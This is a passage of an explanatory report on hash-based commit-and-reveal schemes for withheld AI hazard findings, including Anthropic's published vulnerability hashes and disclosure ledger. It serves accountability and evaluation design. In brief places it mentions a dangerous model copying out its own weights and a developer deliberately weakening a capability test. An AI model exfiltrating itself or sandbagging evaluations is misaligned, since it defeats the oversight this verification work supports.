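# Commit-and-reveal protocols for dangerous findings that AI developers withhold

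## What a commitment can and cannot show about a withheld finding

A commit-and-reveal protocol lets someone keep information secret and reveal it later, while allowing others to check that it hasn't changed. The holder first publishes a short value computed from the information. Once the holder reveals the information, anyone can repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the published value. Cryptographers use these protocols to settle coin tosses between people who cannot meet and to keep sealed bids from leaking to competitors. These protocols may also help AI developers, who sometimes make claims whose evidence is too dangerous to publish.

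A hazard finding is a result that a developer withholds because publishing it could help someone cause serious harm. It may be a capability evaluation, a test showing that a model gives real help with something such as a weapon or a cyberattack. It may be an attack technique, such as a general way past the safeguards on AI models. It may also be a software flaw, which is a narrower error in a particular program and is dangerous until the program's maintainers fix it. A mathematical weakness can undermine a method that many programs share. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses of this kind in internet cryptography in December 2026 but withheld their methods.

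Outsiders have only the developer's word for a finding it withholds. The developer gains credit for the strength of its models and for its own restraint if they believe it, but loses credit it may have earned if they dismiss the announcement as marketing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, conceded that describing unpatched flaws only in outline made some of their claims "difficult to verify", and published hashes of the withheld files. A developer that made no commitment at the time can later claim that it always knew of a danger or that it never knew, or adjust its account to fit what happened.

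### How a hash commitment works

The developer first gathers the files that describe the finding into a sealed record, exact to the last byte. It then runs the record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, for example 256 bits. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked two things of such functions: that they be easy to compute, and that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. The commitment is

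c = H(nonce, record)

where H is the hash function and the nonce is a secret random string, drawn afresh for each record. The developer publishes c and keeps the nonce and the record. To open the commitment it hands both over, and the checker computes the hash and compares it with c. A developer that has lost the nonce cannot do this. Nor can one that has re-saved a file in a way that alters a single byte.

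The commitment scheme must be binding, so that the committer cannot later open the commitment to different content, and hiding, so that outsiders cannot learn the content from the commitment. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, defines each property by a game against an adversary with limited computing power. The adversary wins the binding game by producing one commitment with valid openings to two different records. In the hiding game, the adversary names two records, receives a commitment to one of them chosen at random, and must guess which one it is. The scheme is hiding if the adversary can do only negligibly better than a coin toss.

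Rotem proves limits on both games in a model that treats H as a truly random function. If the nonce and the output are each λ bits long and the adversary computes q hashes, its chance of naming the right record is at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q), and its chance of breaking binding is at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. With λ = 256 and q = 2^80, or about a trillion trillion hashes, the adversary's advantage over random guessing is at most about 2^−176, and its chance of breaking binding is at most about 2^−96. Both bounds are tiny, but the one for binding is much larger.

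No commitment scheme can both hide the record and bind the committer to it against unlimited computing power. If only one record matches the commitment c, an outsider with that power can find it by searching. If several match, a committer with that power can find a second one.

Binding and hiding also depend on different properties of the hash function. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, an arms control proposal by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, attributes binding to collision resistance and hiding to preimage resistance. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same output. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly work back from an output to an input that produces it.

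Preimage resistance does not guarantee hiding, because a function could be hard to invert in full and still leak part of its input. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, make a similar point about collision resistance: a collision-resistant function might reveal some bits of the record even when the committer pads the record with random bits. The simple formula therefore also depends on the assumption that the output of H reveals nothing useful about the input. Rotem's model takes this assumption as given, and nobody has proved it for a real hash function, although Rotem knows of no attack on a natural scheme with a security proof in such a model.

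Halevi and Micali avoid the assumption with a slightly longer construction. The committer picks a random string x and a simple scrambling function h such that h(x) equals the hash of the record, then publishes h and the hash of x. Even an outsider with unlimited computing power gains only an exponentially small advantage from these. The extra step could be worthwhile for a record that may stay sealed for decades, but the plain hash with a nonce looks adequate for most others.

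### Guessing a score

Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and publishes a hash of the score without a nonce. An outsider can find the score by hashing 0, then 1, then 2, and so on until the output matches the published hash. This takes at most 101 guesses, which a phone can make in well under a second.

A longer hash does not make a guessable finding harder to recover. A submission in NIST's *fips202 initial public comments 2023* (2023), which the US standards agency gathered on its SHA-3 family of hash functions, explains that a message's entropy (its uncertainty measured in bits) limits how hard the message is to recover. A choice among 101 equally likely scores has less than 7 bits of entropy, however long the hash is.

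A long record can still be guessed if most of its text is predictable. Test reports tend to follow a template, and outsiders may already know the model's name, the test and the date. If only the score is unknown, and it is a whole number from 0 to 100, they can fill in the template 101 times, hash each version and check which hash matches the published one.

With a 256-bit nonce, the outsider has to guess the nonce and the score together, which leaves about 10^79 combinations. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^53 years to try them all. Even a complete search would reveal little about the score, since most of the wrong scores would by chance have some nonce that produces the same c. This protection lasts only while the nonce stays secret. A developer that reuses one nonce for several records exposes the others to guessing as soon as it opens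 one.

### When the committer writes the record

With an n-bit hash, a forger must try about 2^n documents to match the hash of one that someone else wrote. A developer that writes its own record can prepare many documents before it publishes anything, and it needs only two that share a hash. Because q documents make roughly q²/2 pairs, the developer can expect to find a match after about 2^(n/2) tries. With a toy 40-bit hash, the developer needs about a million tries, while the forger needs about a trillion.

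Binding therefore needs collision resistance, and a hash that is merely hard to invert is not enough. For the same reason, NIST lists separate strengths against collisions and preimages. SHA-256 and SHA3-256 offer 128 bits of security against collisions and 256 against preimages, while the shorter SHA3-224 offers 112 and 224.

Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, showed that a committer can prepare several conflicting predictions under one hash when collision resistance fails. In November 2007 they announced that they had predicted the next year's winner, and committed to the prediction by publishing its hash under MD5, a widely used function whose collision resistance other researchers had broken in 2004. They had prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with the same hash. They computed eleven collisions,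 each joining two files or groups of files, until all twelve shared one hash. They put the bits that produced the collisions inside an image that readers of the file would not see. One collision took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC. Someone who inspected a single file, even bit by bit, could not have told that eleven others shared its hash.

A developer using a broken hash function could prepare two records with the same hash, one in which its model passed a dangerous-capability test and one in which it failed, and later reveal whichever suited it. A nonce does not prevent this, because the developer chooses the nonce too. A signature does not prevent it either. Stevens and colleagues signed the hash that their twelve files shared, and that one signature was valid for all twelve.

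The hash function must resist collisions when the commitment is made. If researchers discover a way to produce collisions years later, an honest old commitment remains valid, because a cheat would then have to match a hash that is already published. Philippe and colleagues therefore treat new collision attacks as a danger to past declarations only if the attacks also let someone find a second input for a given output.

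An AI developer whose models discover weaknesses in cryptography might know of an attack on a hash function before anyone else does, and outsiders could not rule this out. Philippe and colleagues describe a precaution for rival states that could also apply here. Each party proposes a hash function that it trusts, and the protocol combines the functions so that the result resists collisions as long as at least one of them does.

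### What a timestamp adds

A developer that posts a hash on its own website can put any date on it. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the client sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service never sees the document. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) set an internet standard for such services. It requires a trustworthy source of time and forbids the service to examine the hash beyond routine checks of its length and type. It also keeps the requester's identity out of the signed token, so the developer or a registrar has to state whose record it is.

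A dishonest time-stamping service could sign a false date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta proposed including part of each certificate in the ones that follow, so that nobody can insert a back-dated entry into a chain that other clients already hold.

Even an honest timestamp gives only the latest possible date for a finding. A developer could hold a finding for a year before committing to it, and Haber and Stornetta say that a stamp is evidence only against back-dating. Philippe and colleagues establish an earliest date for the commitment by hashing the record together with a random number that an outside party has just supplied, since nobody could have computed that hash before the number existed. The developer must have made the commitment between these two dates, but readers still have to take its word for when it made the discovery.

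### Five claims that readers run together

When a developer opens a record and the hash matches, it is easy to credit the match with more than it can bear. At least five claims are in play:

1. The record existed by a certain date. A timestamped commitment supports this.
2. The record is unchanged. Binding supports this, and Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, join it to the date: the check shows that a document "existed in exactly its current form" at the stated time.
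3. The record is complete. The developer may have left out the test runs that went the other way, or committed to fifty findings and opened the one that now looks prescient. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that commits to many items at once and allows a separate opening of each, can fix a list but cannot show that everything is on it.
4. The record is true. An invented test result hashes as well as a real one. Carlini and colleagues say of their own committed files that the hashes prove nothing about the contents, which "could be empty".
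5. The finding is dangerous. This depends on what the finding would let someone do, who could not do it already, and what defences stand in the way.

A commitment supports only the claims about date and integrity. Philippe and colleagues accept the same limit in their plan for a North Korean declaration of nuclear sites. Inspectors would visit each site as North Korea discloses it, to check whether the entry is correct. If they suspected an undisclosed site, they would name its coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the hashed declaration already included it. If it did not, a special inspection would follow. For an AI developer, the nearest counterpart to these inspectors would be an evaluator that repeats the test or reviews the company's logs.

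A hash cannot show whether a finding is dangerous. To judge that, competent people have to read the record and often repeat the work, and they may still disagree. The commitment only ensures that the developer wrote the record before knowing how events would turn out.

A commitment is useful because a developer that commits to a false or inflated record creates evidence against itself. But that evidence counts only if the record is specific and someone eventually sees it, and the hash function guarantees neither. The protocol's designers have to decide what a record must contain to be exact enough for a later reader to test, which findings a developer must register, and whether to include tests that found nothing.

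The designer also has to decide who can open a commitment, since a developer that alone holds the record and the nonce can decline to produce them. The designer has to consider exposure too, because rivals or attackers may learn something from a new entry appearing on a given day, even when the hash hides its input perfectly. Other decisions are which dates or events should force an opening, and how long a danger can justify delay. A registrar has to receive and date the commitments, keep the register, and report when a developer refuses to open one. Regulators, safety institutes and independent evaluators are the obvious candidates for that job.

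## Anthropic's published hashes for undisclosed software vulnerabilities

Anthropic has published hash commitments to software flaws since April 2026, first in a blog post and then in a public ledger. Software flaws suit a commit-and-reveal protocol better than most hazard findings because much of the danger passes once maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix, and outsiders can then check the opened record against the program's code. But outsiders have struggled to establish when Anthropic made some of its commitments and whether it has opened them on time.

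### The fifteen hashes of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. In a technical post that day, Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious flaws and said maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found. They described a few of the patched flaws in detail. They also published SHA3-224 hashes of 15 documents whose contents they withheld.

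Seven of these documents are reports that explain a flaw, and eight are proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate one. Six of the 15 concern flaws that let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it. Three concern cryptography libraries and two concern web browsers. The other four concern a phone's lock screen, a remote attack that crashes an operating system, a logic error in the Linux kernel, and a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers sharing a cloud server.

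Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document "no later than 90 plus 45 days" after reporting the flaw to the affected party. These periods match Anthropic's disclosure policy at the time, which gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and users 45 days to install the fix. If Anthropic had reported every flaw by the day of the post, the last deadline would have been 20 August 2026. But the post gave no reporting dates, and Anthropic was still reporting some of the flaws. For several hashes, the post also made the document's release depend on a patch, which might never come. Readers in April therefore could not work out when a particular document was due.

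A copy of the post stored on 17 July still showed all 15 as hashes, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any of them since. Some of the flaws behind them have probably become public by other routes, though. Four of the hashes have likely counterparts:

- Two hashes cover a report and a proof of concept for FreeBSD, a free operating system. Johnston (2026), in *tty*, the public note on a FreeBSD fix, recorded writing the fix on 23 March and adding it to the main code on 21 April. In FreeBSD's *tty*, the project's own page for the change, the developers credit Carlini with reporting the flaw.
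- One hash covers a report on a way around certificate checks, which the post described as public since that morning. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) gives 7 April as the publication date of such a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library.
- One hash covers the flaw in a virtual machine monitor. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Amazon submitted a flaw of this kind in its Firecracker software on 7 April. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, thanked Anthropic for reporting it.

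These matches rest on descriptions and dates, and none of the publications opens an April hash. That would take the original file.

### The reasoning behind the April hashes

Carlini and colleagues say they rely on preimage resistance to keep the documents secret. They add that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. But that guarantee depends on collision resistance, because Anthropic wrote the documents itself.

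The mistake does not weaken the 15 commitments, because SHA3-224 also resists collisions. Finding one would take about 2^112 hashes, or some 160 million years at a billion billion hashes a second. However, a designer who copied the reasoning might choose a function such as MD5, which is still hard to invert but does not resist collisions.

Each hash covers only a document, and the post mentions no nonce. A missing nonce would matter less here than for a test score, because a full report or working exploit is too long for outsiders to guess its exact text. A maintainer who received the same file from Anthropic could hash it and find the result in the list.

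At most one of the files can literally be empty, despite the post's admission that they "could be empty," because the 15 hashes all differ and, without a nonce, every empty file has the same hash. The others could still hold nonsense, so Anthropic's credibility in April rested mainly on the patched flaws it described in full, which anyone could check.

### The disclosure ledger

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic launched a dashboard for its vulnerability work, including a ledger with a separate hash for each finding. The next day Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that the dashboard uses "disclosed" in the unusual sense of "reported to maintainers", not made public.

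Anthropic (2026) gave the launch figures in the first version of the page, and Anthropic (2026) gave the later ones in the version of 2 November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by that review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
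| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | up to 1,611 | 7,349 |

The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include other Claude models. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms checking them, and warns that these may include false positives.

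The ledger has more entries than there are reported flaws because it also includes findings that Anthropic plans to report and entries it has since withdrawn or marked as duplicates. It covers only about a fifth as many findings as the candidate list, and the remaining candidates have no public commitment.

*About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines each commitment as the SHA-3-512 hash of a JSON document, a text file of named fields. The longer hash raises collision resistance from 112 bits to 256. The file must be canonical, with its fields in alphabetical order, no spaces between the parts and one fixed character encoding, so that the same facts always give the same hash.

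The record holds the finding's identifier, title and class; the project; the version and location of the faulty code; and the times when Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the record. It also holds a description, the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. Anthropic enters "null" for anything it did not know or chose not to commit to.

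Another field in the record holds a SHA-256 hash of the proof-of-concept exploit, which commits Anthropic to that exploit without including it. Anthropic could then reveal the description, keep the exploit secret, and still prove later which exploit it had.

An entry becomes more informative in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
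| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project, the class of flaw and normally the full record |

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, but it can mark an entry as withdrawn or as a duplicate. It marks an entry as withdrawn when it retracts the finding, when the flaw turns out to be already known, or when someone edits the details, since an edited record has a new hash and needs a new entry. It marks an entry as a duplicate when another of its own findings describes the same flaw. If Anthropic has not yet revealed the entry, readers see only the hash, the commitment date and the new status. A revealed entry keeps its identifier, and Anthropic adds the date of the change and the reason, if it has recorded one.

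### Checking one opened entry

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) is a short opened entry, about an access-control flaw in Temporal, a platform for automated workflows. A reader can check it as follows:

1. Download the file that Anthropic calls the preimage. This is the sealed record.
2. Compute the file's SHA-3-512 hash, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512 preimage.json`.
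3. Compare the result with the hash in the ledger, which has 128 hexadecimal digits and begins 6f20094036e4.
4. Compare the fields in the file with the report on the page.

The page also displays the record with line breaks and indents for readability. A reader who hashes that version will get a different result, even though the facts are the same.

A match shows that the record is the one Anthropic hashed. To learn when Anthropic committed to it, the reader needs an earlier copy of the ledger that contains the hash. No such copy can exist for this entry, because Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May, after the dates it gives for the commitment (8 May) and the opening (20 May). Readers of the ledger therefore first saw the hash when the record was already open, and had to take the commitment date on trust.

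Five of the record's 15 fields are null, including the location of the faulty code, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the hash of a proof of concept. Anthropic explains that Claude found the flaw by analysing the code and that nobody had yet reproduced it on a running system. Its entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, is better evidence that the flaw is real.

The sealed record also preserves Claude's severity rating of "critical". Anthropic's November dashboard lists the same flaw as "low". Without the sealed rating, a developer could quietly lower its original claim after others had judged the flaw less serious.

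### Dates from Anthropic's own records

Two other opened entries have commitment dates that cannot be the dates when their hashes were computed. *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, Anthropic's entry for the Botan flaw, gives 28 March as the commitment date, but the sealed record includes its own creation time, which is 14 May. The hash covers that field, so Anthropic could not have computed it 47 days earlier without already knowing the creation time to the second.

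Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* gives a commitment date of 19 March, 56 days before the record was created on 14 May. The stated commitment time matches the discovery time inside the record to the minute, probably because Anthropic took both from the same log.

By 14 May both flaws were public. Botan's had been public for five weeks, and FreeBSD's fix had been in the main code for three. So the hashes kept nothing secret, and they cannot show that Anthropic knew of the flaws first. If Anthropic opened the April hashes, they would be much better evidence of that, at least for FreeBSD.

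The FreeBSD ledger entry also cannot replace the April pair of hashes because opening it does not let readers check the exploit. In April, Anthropic hashed the report and the proof of concept separately. The ledger record's proof-of-concept field is null, although the report in the record refers to attached exploits.

None of this suggests that Anthropic made up the discoveries. Johnston wrote FreeBSD's fix on 23 March, so FreeBSD must have known of the flaw by then, and its developers credit Carlini with the report. Because this evidence comes from the recipient of the report, it is better evidence of the discovery date than the ledger's own entry.

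At launch, Anthropic wrote that the ledger made it possible to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. By November it had dropped this claim. It now explains that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash.

Anthropic could fix this with little effort. It already publishes a checksum for each dated version of the dashboard, a single SHA-3-512 hash of the underlying data. If it sent each checksum to an outside time-stamping service, the stamp would show that every hash in that version existed by the stamped date. Readers could then check the dates in Anthropic's records for new hashes, though not for older ones that nobody saved at the time.

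### Guesses, edits and withdrawn records

Anthropic's listed fields do not include a nonce. As with the April documents, an outsider would have to guess long passages of free text exactly, so the content is probably safe, but this depends on how much Anthropic writes. A maintainer who has the report already knows most of the text, and might find the matching entry by trying possible creation times and severity ratings. Adding a random 256-bit field would make guessing impractical regardless of the text, and Anthropic could publish that field when it reveals the rest of the record.

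The rules on withdrawal leave a larger gap, because readers cannot tell how many withdrawn hashes were for mistaken findings. If a maintainer shows that a finding is wrong and Anthropic withdraws the entry before revealing it, readers see a crossed-out hash. They see the same thing if Anthropic corrects a spelling mistake and creates a new entry. A developer could therefore hide its failures by withdrawing them all.

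Anthropic could publish a reason for each withdrawal and link each edited entry to its replacement. A link to the new hash need not reveal anything about the flaw. Anthropic could also link an unopened duplicate to the surviving entry, which it now does only after an opening. Readers would still have to rely on Anthropic's stated reason until the linked record was opened and they could check it.

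Anthropic can also withdraw what it has revealed, which it calls clearing the reveal. The hash and the identifiers stay on the page, but Anthropic withholds the report and the sealed record again. This may be justified, for instance if it published a dangerous detail by mistake. Outsiders can then check the record against the hash only from a copy saved while the record was open.

### VulnCheck's criticism and the August update

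Less than three weeks after the ledger's launch, Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026) counted ten unopened findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and another 168 that would pass it within 30 days. Anthropic had not updated the ledger since the launch, and Garrity thought the coming month would show whether the company meant to maintain it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in how others report them.

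Garrity also found gaps in the ledger. It listed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's announcement referred to 88 published advisories. The ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 of the 27, though Garrity found that all of them had one. It also omitted the FreeBSD flaw that the April post had described in full.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August. Anthropic therefore opened none of the 168 findings in it by the 90-day mark, and the last of them were about seven weeks late when the update came. Some may have qualified for an extension, and maintainers may have published others in their own advisories.

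The update also made the opening dates harder to trust. Garrity noticed that the ledger's stated dates did not match the days when findings appeared. The Botan and FreeBSD entries are probably examples. Anthropic gives 2 June as the opening date for both, but a week later Garrity had found nothing new on the ledger since its launch.

After the update, Garrity counted 2,736 entries: 202 fixed, 245 withdrawn, two duplicates, 2,096 with maintainers and 191 that had not yet reached maintainers. By then, the 90-day limit had passed for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by the launch. Even if all the fixed, withdrawn and duplicate entries were among those flaws, the other 1,147 were still marked only as reported.

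If Anthropic had applied the 90-day limit strictly, it would have published details of around a thousand flaws with no known fix. Delaying may well have been safer. But Anthropic could have announced an extension, which would have let readers of the ledger distinguish a deliberate delay from neglect.

Garrity pointed out that withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because edits also produce withdrawn entries and a flaw can be real without having a fix. But Anthropic gives no reasons for withdrawals before an opening, so outsiders can't tell which ones were due to errors and which to edits.

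Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The outside firms that Anthropic hired agreed with Claude far more often than the maintainers did, and in November Anthropic reported exact agreement on 88% of 1,868 findings. It adds that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw.

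Garrity also compared the dashboard's total of 421 patched flaws with the 202 that the ledger showed as fixed, and found that the separate advisory lists did not match the main ledger. Anthropic says it leaves out an advisory until the disclosure window has closed and the issuing body has published it. This explains part of the mismatch, but not why the main ledger had 82 CVE numbers and the separate CVE list only 70.

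Anthropic has since corrected some of these problems. The November dashboard includes the FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had missed in June. Anthropic now also keeps a public list of changes between updates, where it explains that three totals fell in November because it stopped counting many duplicates it had found. The dashboard's headline figures still do not show how many records Anthropic has opened, or how many it opened late.

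### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter periods for flaws that the company reports on or after 1 January 2027. The older periods still apply to flaws it reports before then.

| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
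| All other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Usual wait after a patch before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Extension if the maintainer is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the new policy sets a target of seven days, which can be extended by seven more. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the normal period ends. Anthropic also reserves the right to change deadlines in exceptional circumstances.

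Garrity had complained in June that the old policy contained two timelines. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was earlier, but also said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to an outline of the flaw and the second to a complete account. The new policy shortens both timelines but does not say which one determines when a ledger entry is opened. If Anthropic adds them together, as it did in April, the full record of a critical flaw would be due within 60 days instead of 135, before any extension.

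The change will also briefly reverse the order in which some findings fall due. The basic limit for a critical flaw reported on 31 December 2026 ends on 31 March 2027, while the limit for one reported a day later ends on 31 January. The ledger does not show when Anthropic sent a report until Anthropic opens the entry, so for some entries from around the new year, readers will not be able to tell which limit applies or whether Anthropic has missed it.

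## What to commit to: descriptions, model weights and evaluation outputs

A sealed record about a software flaw can name a version of public code, which anyone can later fetch and check for the flaw. The result of a dangerous-capability test is harder to check because the model is usually secret, the test may be secret too, and a second run will rarely give exactly the same result. A developer therefore has to seal more than its claim if it wants the record to settle anything when opened.

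A developer can commit to any of the following items: a written description of the finding, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), the test's setup, its outputs and, if the finding is an attack, the attack itself.

### A dated description

The easiest record to make is a page of text. Suppose a developer seals the sentence "One of our models shows worrying cyber capabilities." A year later, criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and the developer reveals the sentence as proof that it foresaw the danger. But the sentence would fit almost any incident, because it doesn't specify which model, what the model did, how often it succeeded or how much this worried the developer. If each of those four points allows three readings, the sentence covers 81 claims, and the developer can choose among them after the event, including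 the mildest if it wants to play down the danger.

The hash does not help here, because it fixes the words and not what they mean. The description itself has to fix at least six things:

- **Model:** the exact version, and whether its safeguards were on.
- **Task:** what the developer asked the model to do.
- **Success criterion:** the rule that separated a success from a failure.
- **Result:** the number of attempts and the number of successes.
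- **Date:** when the test took place, which may be well before the commitment.
- **Severity judgement:** the developer's own rating, the scale it used and its reasons.

A description that meets this standard might read: "On 3 March, checkpoint 1140 of model M, with safeguards off, took over a simulated company network in 37 of 100 attempts. We counted an attempt as a success if the model gained administrator rights on the central server within eight hours. We rate this 'high' on version 2 of our risk scale." This description is worth sealing because it could turn out to be false in several specific ways. It also gives an attacker no method, so the developer might be able to open it years before the rest of the record.

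Developers may be tempted to leave out the severity judgement because it is the part most likely to embarrass them and the part that hindsight changes most easily. When an outside firm revises its rating of a software flaw, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the sealed one on the opened entry. A record of a capability test could also show both ratings.

A good description, once revealed, shows what the developer claimed and when, but a checker needs the model to find out whether the claim was true.

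### The model weights

A hash of the weights identifies one exact model. This matters because a developer may train many versions under one name and may sell a different version from the one it tested. When the developer opens the commitment, an evaluator who receives the weights can confirm that the developer had them on the commitment date.

However, changing a single bit of the weight files changes the hash, even if the model behaves just as before. Saving the same weights in another file format or splitting them across a different number of files also changes it. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model takes less computing power to run, changes the hash and may slightly change the model's behaviour. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the developer swapped the model, because an honest developer that converted its archive to a newer format would also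 fail the check. To avoid this, the developer should hash the files exactly as the test loaded them and keep that copy unchanged.

A model needs other files besides its weights to run. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard that covers all these files together. The developer makes a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. The list can include the weights, the configuration files, the datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the same arrangement, in which each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. The developer then signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

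With a manifest, a checker can see which file has changed. A mismatch in a licence file means little, while one in the weights or the tokenizer needs an explanation. The signature shows who vouched for the files, but neither it nor the hashes show that the developer tested them.

The manifest should go inside the sealed record, where the nonce protects it. Otherwise, if the developer had tested a model whose weights anyone can download, outsiders could identify it by hashing public models one by one until they found a match.

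None of this is useful if the developer deletes the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this goes beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

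The promise has gaps for a register of hazard findings. Developers often run dangerous-capability tests on mid-training checkpoints or versions without safeguards, which may never be released publicly or used much internally. The promise also lasts only as long as the company. Even while Anthropic keeps a model's weights, it may stop serving the model, because cost and complexity grow with the number of models it serves. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired that model in January 2026. A checker who wanted to rerun a test on a retired model would need someone to set it up again. The sealed record should therefore state how long the developer will keep the tested checkpoint, and in what form.

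Developers may also have reason to delete some weights. *On model weight preservation* considers a model so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down at once. Keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, because thieves might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. But deletion would rule out rerunning the test later, and the case for deletion is strongest where outsiders would most want to check the findings. Before deleting such a model, a developer could let an outside evaluator repeat the test and seal its own report, though other outsiders would then have to rely on the evaluator's word.

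### The test setup

A model's success rate on a task depends on how the developer runs the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 37 of 100 tasks. If the developer allowed one try per task, the model succeeded in 37% of tries. If the developer allowed ten tries and counted a task as solved when any of them worked, a success rate of 4.5% per try would give about the same total, since 1 − 0.955^10 ≈ 0.37. The model that succeeds in 37% of tries is more dangerous to a victim who would notice the first failed attack.

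The record should therefore hold the prompts, the tools and other software the model could use, the sampling settings and the compute budget. Sampling settings control how the model chooses among next words. They include the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. The compute budget covers the number of tries, the amount of text the model may write and the time it may take.

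Revealing the test setup lets others repeat the test. If the developer committed to the setup before the first run, revealing it also shows that the developer did not choose the success criterion after seeing the results. It is therefore better to make two commitments, one to the setup before the first run and one to the results afterwards.

The setup does not show that the test was good. A developer that wanted a low score could give the model poor tools or stop it early. But an evaluator who opens the record can see those choices, and can run the same weights with better tools to find out how much they mattered.

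Evaluation setups also stop working sooner than weights do, because a test may depend on a live website, a software package that its maintainers later withdraw, or another company's model that grades the answers. The developer can save copies of the website and the package but not of the other company's model, so it would do better to grade with a model whose weights it holds.

A public opening also has a drawback, because it may make the test unreliable for later models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite evidence that scores rise when test questions leak into a model's training data. Once the prompts are public, a later model may do well because it has already seen them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by checking the setup in private.

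### Evaluation outputs

The outputs of a test are the transcripts of what the model wrote and did, the grader's decision on each attempt, and the total score. A record that holds only the score shows only that the developer wrote down a number. With the transcripts, later readers can grade the attempts again and see whether they agree with the grader's decisions.

Regrading matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of failures. If the model really succeeded once in 100 attempts, the grader would report about six successes, and five of them would be false. If the model really succeeded 37 times, the same grader would add only about three false ones. The record should therefore include the grader's instructions and its reasons for each decision, so that readers can look for this kind of error.

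A hash of a transcript can't show that the committed model produced it. An employee could have written the transcript, edited out hints that a human gave, or taken it from a stronger model. A checker can either rerun the test and compare the scores, or try to establish that the committed model wrote the transcript.

### Running the test again

When the developer that committed to 37 successes in 100 attempts opens its commitment, an evaluator might load the committed weights, follow the committed setup and get 29 successes. Whether this contradicts the record depends on how much two runs of the same model can differ by chance.

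Treat each attempt as an independent trial with a 37% chance of success. Then:

- The variance of the number of successes in one run is 100 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 23.3.
- The difference between two independent runs has twice that variance, about 46.6.
- Its standard deviation is the square root of 46.6, about 6.8.
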